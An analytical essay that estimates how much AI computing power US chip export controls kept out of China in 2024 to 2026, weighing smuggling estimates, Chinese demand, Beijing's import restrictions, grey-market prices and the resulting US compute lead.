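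Adapting a published model to a specialised task, known as fine-tuning, takes even less. Suppose a research group wants to train a 30-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of its own documents, roughly a thousand books. At about six operations per parameter per token, this takes

6 × 30 × 10⁹ × 100 × 10⁶ = 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A single server with eight H100s would finish in about two hours at 30% utilisation. Seven servers are therefore quite useful to a university laboratory or a military research unit, even though they don't affect who builds the best model. A control that keeps 95% of chips out of China could still fail to keep chips from the military.

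Reinforcement learning lets a developer with a moderate number of chips get more out of a model it already has. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, doesn't reflect this stage. According to 凤凰网, the figures he published show how large its effect can be. Three successive Claude Sonnet models of 2024 and 2025 had almost the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than o3 but scored 137 on the index, compared with 149 for o3. A developer that can't do a bigger pretraining run can therefore still improve its models, although reinforcement learning on this scale also needs a lot of compute.

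A few hundred or a few thousand chips are also enough to test new ideas on small models before trying them on large ones. Kaplan's account of algorithmic progress suggests that such experiments matter a great deal, because a method that halves the compute a run needs helps that run as much as doubling the number of chips would.

Models short of the frontier can be dangerous too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had Zhipu's GLM 5.3 attack the Firefox browser in a controlled test. The model built working exploits for six versions, for about $1,000 each. At $2 an hour, $1,000 pays for 500 H100-hours, which one eight-chip server provides in under three days.

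## How much compute the controls withhold despite leakage

Assuming Chinese companies would otherwise have bought 15 to 20% of Nvidia's output, Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling implies that the chip controls kept roughly 0.9 to 1.5 million H100e out of mainland China in 2024 and 2025. That is about 60 to 70% of what the controls would have kept out if everyone had obeyed them. If smuggling was at the top of Epoch AI's range, the amount kept out could be close to zero.

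The quantity to estimate is

compute withheld = compute China would have had without the controls − compute it has.

The chip controls withhold the difference between the compute China would have without them and the compute it has, including smuggled chips. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the first amount, which assumes that the United States sells China the same AI chips as everyone else but keeps its separate controls on chipmaking equipment and memory.

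### How many chips China would have bought

Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25% of its revenue in China, according to McGuire. It had about 90% of the Chinese market for AI compute (Blablová and Rahman 2025, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). One way to estimate what China would have bought without the controls is to apply the 20 to 25% revenue share to Nvidia's later output.

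McGuire cites Jensen Huang's statement that Nvidia would make four to five million AI chips in 2025, double the number for 2024, and a report that 80% of them would be Blackwells. At the midpoint, this gives

2025: 3.6 million × 2.5 + 0.9 million × 1 = 9.9 million H100e

2024: 2.25 million × 1 = 2.25 million H100e,

or about 12.2 million in all. (This counts every older chip as a full H100, because without the controls Nvidia would have had no reason to make the H20.) A fifth of that is 2.4 million H100e. China's legal H20 purchases came to 224,000, so the controls would have withheld about 2.2 million if nobody had smuggled anything. The calculation starts in 2024 because Chinese companies could still buy H800s until October 2023.

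A fifth may be too high, because much of Nvidia's revenue before the controls came from chips for video games, and American demand for AI chips has since risen sharply. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) puts the 2026 investment plans of five large US companies at almost $700 billion. McGuire says US cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, which would put the Chinese total at around $100 billion. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026. At that rate, a fifth of a year's revenue would be $86 billion, which would leave Chinese companies little money for buildings or electricity. McGuire says they spend so little because they can't get the chips. He may be right, but to buy that many they would have had to raise their budgets a great deal.

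The share could also have been higher. CNAS says that in 2024 and 2025 the most common obstacle for AI companies was finding data centres with enough power. China has plenty of electricity, so its companies could have bought chips that American companies lacked the power to run.

The closest thing to a published estimate is McGuire's scenario from December 2025, in which China buys three million H200s in 2026. Those chips would provide about 9% of the computing power that Nvidia produces that year. The scenario assumes that Chinese companies want them all, that Nvidia's production grows by half each year, and that Beijing lets the chips in. CNAS, by contrast, argues that TSMC and the memory makers can't expand quickly enough, so every chip sold to China is one fewer for the United States and its allies. When H200 sales stalled in March 2026, for example, Nvidia moved the manufacturing capacity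 to its next generation of chips, which American companies had already ordered. If CNAS is right, Chinese companies would have had to outbid American ones, and the United States and its allies would have lost about as much compute as China gained.

### Low, median and high smuggling

The table starts with four possible shares of Nvidia's 2024 and 2025 output and subtracts the H20s and then the smuggled chips from each. Figures are in millions of H100e, and brackets show the share still blocked.

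| China's share of Nvidia's output without controls | Withheld if nobody smuggled | Smuggling of 0.29 | Smuggling of 0.66 | Smuggling of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.70 (71%) | 0.33 (33%) | None |
| 15% | 1.60 | 1.31 (82%) | 0.94 (59%) | 0.00 (0%) |
| 20% | 2.21 | 1.92 (87%) | 1.55 (70%) | 0.61 (27%) |
| 25% | 2.81 | 2.52 (90%) | 2.15 (77%) | 1.21 (43%) |

The top right cell is probably impossible, because Chinese buyers are unlikely to have bought more chips from smugglers, at a mark-up and without a warranty, than they would have bought legally at the normal price. If smugglers brought in 1.6 million H100e, Chinese demand, including the H20s, must have been at least 15% of Nvidia's output. So evidence that raises the estimate of smuggling should also raise the estimate of demand, which makes it harder to show that smugglers replaced all the chips the controls blocked.

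In all three columns smuggling exceeds the legal H20 trade, so nobody can defend the controls by saying that buyers mostly obeyed them.

If China would have bought a fifth or more of Nvidia's output, the controls withheld at least 600,000 H100e under every smuggling estimate in the table. Under the low and median estimates, they withheld some compute whatever the share. Leakage makes the controls futile only if smuggling was near the top of Epoch AI's range and Chinese demand was close to the minimum that so much smuggling implies. But under the high estimate, the controls blocked at most half of the compute they target for every share in the table.

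#### Chips that replaced the missing ones

These figures cover foreign chips in mainland China. The shortfall in the total compute available to Chinese companies is smaller because they replaced some of the missing chips.

Without the controls, Chinese companies would have bought fewer domestic chips. ChinaTalk counts 904,000 H100e of domestic chips at the end of 2025. If half of them exist only because buyers couldn't get Nvidia's, the median shortfall in the 20% row falls from 1.55 million H100e to 1.1 million. Chinese companies also used about 1 million H100e in data centres abroad. If they would have put all of that in China without the controls, the shortfall falls further, to 0.1 million.

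That last step goes too far, because ByteDance would want some data centres near its foreign users anyway. Even so, until the November 2026 rule on remote access, the controls may have affected where Chinese companies' chips were located more than how much compute the companies had.

### The chips that Beijing kept out

The United States allowed H200 sales to China in 2026, which served as a rough test of Chinese demand, and very few chips arrived. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) carries a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November. Their combined computing power is nearly equal to Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025. The United States had approved ten Chinese buyers, but several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 chips each, according to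 AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter came to

$2.4 billion ÷ $107.6 billion ≈ 2.2%

of its data-centre revenue. Nvidia had not expected even that much. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, reported in August that the company still forecast no data-centre revenue from China after the first shipments.

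The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At Epoch AI's central price, 600,000 H200s would cost about $15 billion, more than six times what Nvidia says it sold. US officials were also still describing exports as minimal in July. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the chips as sales, or the two people who gave Reuters the number may be wrong.

Either way, the small volumes are poor evidence that Chinese companies didn't want the chips. AsiaOne reports that Beijing held back approval despite demand from technology firms. The US terms were also restrictive. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, most of the licensed chips have to stay in Hong Kong, which can't supply enough power for them.

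McGuire argued in December 2025 that Beijing was almost certainly refusing American chips as a negotiating tactic, to get Washington to approve better ones. That looked reasonable when the chip was the H20. Washington then approved a chip with six times the processing power, and Beijing still kept most of those chips out for nearly a year. Beijing may be holding out for Blackwells, but a government that urgently wanted compute would probably have taken the 600,000 chips while it negotiated. The usual explanation, that Beijing wants to reduce its dependence on American technology, now seems more likely.

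This matters for the estimate because US rules can't take the credit for chips that Beijing would have refused anyway. Beijing began restricting the H20 after July 2025. Suppose it would have shut out all Nvidia chips from August whatever Washington did. In the 20% row, China would then have missed five months of purchases:

2.0 million × 5/12 ≈ 0.8 million H100e

The amount US controls withheld falls to about 0.7 million at the median and to zero at the high estimate. However, Beijing let its companies buy Nvidia's best chips freely before 2022. If it later restricted those purchases because Washington had shown it could cut off the supply, its restrictions are partly an effect of the US controls.

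Nvidia has stopped these shipments without explaining why, so there won't be much more evidence from this source soon.

### What prices can show

In mid-2025, B200 servers reportedly sold for about 50% more in China than in the United States. That premium is at the bottom of the range Epoch AI gives for the whole grey market.

A premium shows that some buyers wanted the chips enough to pay extra. It also compensates smugglers for expenses and risks such as shell companies, false paperwork, seized shipments and prison. If neither were true, more sellers would enter the market until the premium disappeared.

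It doesn't show how many chips the controls withheld, because that depends on how strongly buyers react to price. If a 1% rise in price reduces purchases by about 0.5%, a 50% premium reduces them by

1 − 1.5^(−0.5) ≈ 18%.

If purchases fall by about 2% for every 1% rise in price, the same premium reduces them by 56%. Nobody has measured how strongly Chinese buyers of AI chips respond to price. Grey-market prices may also not reflect demand from the largest Chinese companies, if they avoid smuggled chips for fear of sanctions.

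The few prices from 2026 are much higher. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a university procurement notice dated 21 October listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan each. At seven yuan to the dollar, that is about $62,000, 2.4 times Epoch AI's central price for 2025. By late October, one quote for an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China was about three times the price a year earlier, though EconoTimes couldn't confirm that anyone had paid it.

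These price increases in China may not mean that US controls had become more effective, partly because chips became scarce everywhere. CNAS cites an index showing that the cost of renting a B200 rose from about $4.40 an hour in January 2026 to more than $5.04 in March, and says that some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025. If the US price of an H200 server doubled over the year while the Chinese price tripled, the ratio of the Chinese price to the US price rose by only half.

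Second, Washington was licensing H200s by then. With 600,000 of them reportedly a few miles from the mainland, a high H200 price in Shanghai or Beijing probably had more to do with China's import approvals than with US export licenses. B200 or B300 prices would be a better guide, since the United States has never allowed the sale of either chip to China. The best recent example is the alleged Qingyang deal for B300 servers, at four and a half times the US rental rate, but it is a single contract and Moonshot denies involvement.

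### China's compute beside America's

Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled compute is about 3% of the world's AI compute, which implies a world total of about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites Epoch AI estimates that the United States had about 70% of the total and China about 15%. The 15% figure is higher than the mainland share implied by ChinaTalk's count, and closer to the share that includes chips used remotely. Epoch AI's later data on chip ownership also imply a smaller Chinese share, about 8% including smuggled chips.

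If the US share is right, the United States had about 15.4 million H100e. The next table compares this with ChinaTalk's figures for legal and domestic compute in mainland China plus each smuggling estimate. In the scenario without controls, China is assumed to buy a fifth of Nvidia's output, and all the extra chips are subtracted from the US total.

| Smuggled H100e | Compute in mainland China | US lead with controls | US lead without controls |
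|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.65 million | 9.3 times | 3.8 times |
| 660,000 | 2.02 million | 7.6 times | 3.9 times |
| 1.6 million | 2.96 million | 5.2 times | 4.1 times |

The controls have about doubled the American lead at the median estimate and increased it by a quarter at the high estimate. The United States has at least five times as much compute as mainland China in every row, but it would have had a large lead without any controls, so the size of the lead isn't evidence that the controls work.

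The gap in computing capacity is even wider between the largest Chinese and US sites. Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia is one of the biggest in China. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, it had about 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of power for computing after a third building opened in August 2026. In November Epoch AI estimated that Horinger had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest US site. Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power, so its Huawei chips need roughly two and a half times as much electricity for the same rated computing. The entire smuggled stock, at the central estimate, has about eight times Horinger's computing capacity and little more than half of Colossus 2's.

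Horinger runs on Huawei's own chips, so it is better evidence about the limits of Chinese manufacturing than about smuggling. A single site is also weak evidence of a national total. But training is easier with the chips in one place, and Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of only 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

### What Chinese developers say

McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly said access to compute is its biggest constraint, most recently in the technical paper for its V3.2 model in December 2025. Researchers from Alibaba and Zhipu made similar complaints the following month.

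American developers also say they are short of compute. CNAS collected statements to that effect from the heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in April 2026 that there was "not going to be enough compute in the world to meet the demand". These companies have several times as many chips as Chinese developers, so Chinese complaints of a shortage are weak evidence of how much compute the US controls withhold.

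DeepSeek may have enough chips to serve its paying customers despite the shortage. In July 2026, someone leaked a transcript of a private meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that Liang described an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells. Cunningham estimates that these chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran DeepSeek's smaller V4 model. He puts demand from paying customers at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, not counting the free chatbot.

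Cunningham says Nvidia's GB300 is worth three to five of Huawei's chips for inference but eight to ten for training a frontier model. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to save their Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs. Blablová and Rahman report that ByteDance and Tencent have described dividing their hardware in a similar way. This is better evidence of scarcity than a company's complaint about it, because running two kinds of hardware with different software is expensive.

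### Why the gap in models is only months

The best Chinese models are some months behind the American leaders, which may seem too close for a country with an eighth of the compute. But part of the gap in compute would exist anyway, and a large difference in compute can translate into a short delay. At McGuire's growth rate for frontier training runs, 4.2 times a year, a developer with half as much compute reaches a given size of run

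log 2 ÷ log 4.2 ≈ 0.48 years,

or about six months, later. Applied to the table of US leads, this means that the controls delay China by about eight months with low smuggling, six at the median and two at the high estimate.

This is only a rough guide. A follower can save compute by copying methods or, as the White House alleges of Moonshot, by training on a leader's outputs, which would shorten the delay. If frontier runs are now growing more slowly, as Anthropic's figures for 2026 suggest, the same shortage of compute would cause a longer delay. Still, a gap of some months is about what one would expect from partly effective controls, so it doesn't show that they have failed.

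Domestic chips could further reduce the controls' effect. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. Cunningham finds this technically plausible and estimates that the final run took about 33 days. LongCat performs worse than frontier models, but he calculates that 50,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DTs could complete a run the size of Kimi K3's in about 49 days. The same number of Nvidia GB300s could in theory do it in five. He concludes that the controls increasingly affect how Chinese developers build models, and at what cost, rather than whether they can.

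How fast this changes depends on how many chips China can make. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that SMIC could produce tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it gave all its advanced capacity to them, which would remove one bottleneck. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory will fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory rises from nearly three times to nine. If memory limits production at both companies, Nvidia would still make

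11 × 9 ≈ 100 times

as much computing power as Huawei in 2028.

That forecast seems to underestimate Huawei's output in 2026. If Nvidia had 73 times as much memory as Huawei and got nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte, Huawei would produce about 0.5% as much as Nvidia, or fewer than 100,000 H100e on McGuire's assumptions about how many chips Nvidia makes. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators, or at least 190,000 H100e, in the first half of the year. Huawei may have built many of them with memory that it stockpiled before the US controls of December 2024. If so, its output could fall when the stockpile runs out, and the chip controls would again withhold more compute even if smuggling stayed the same.
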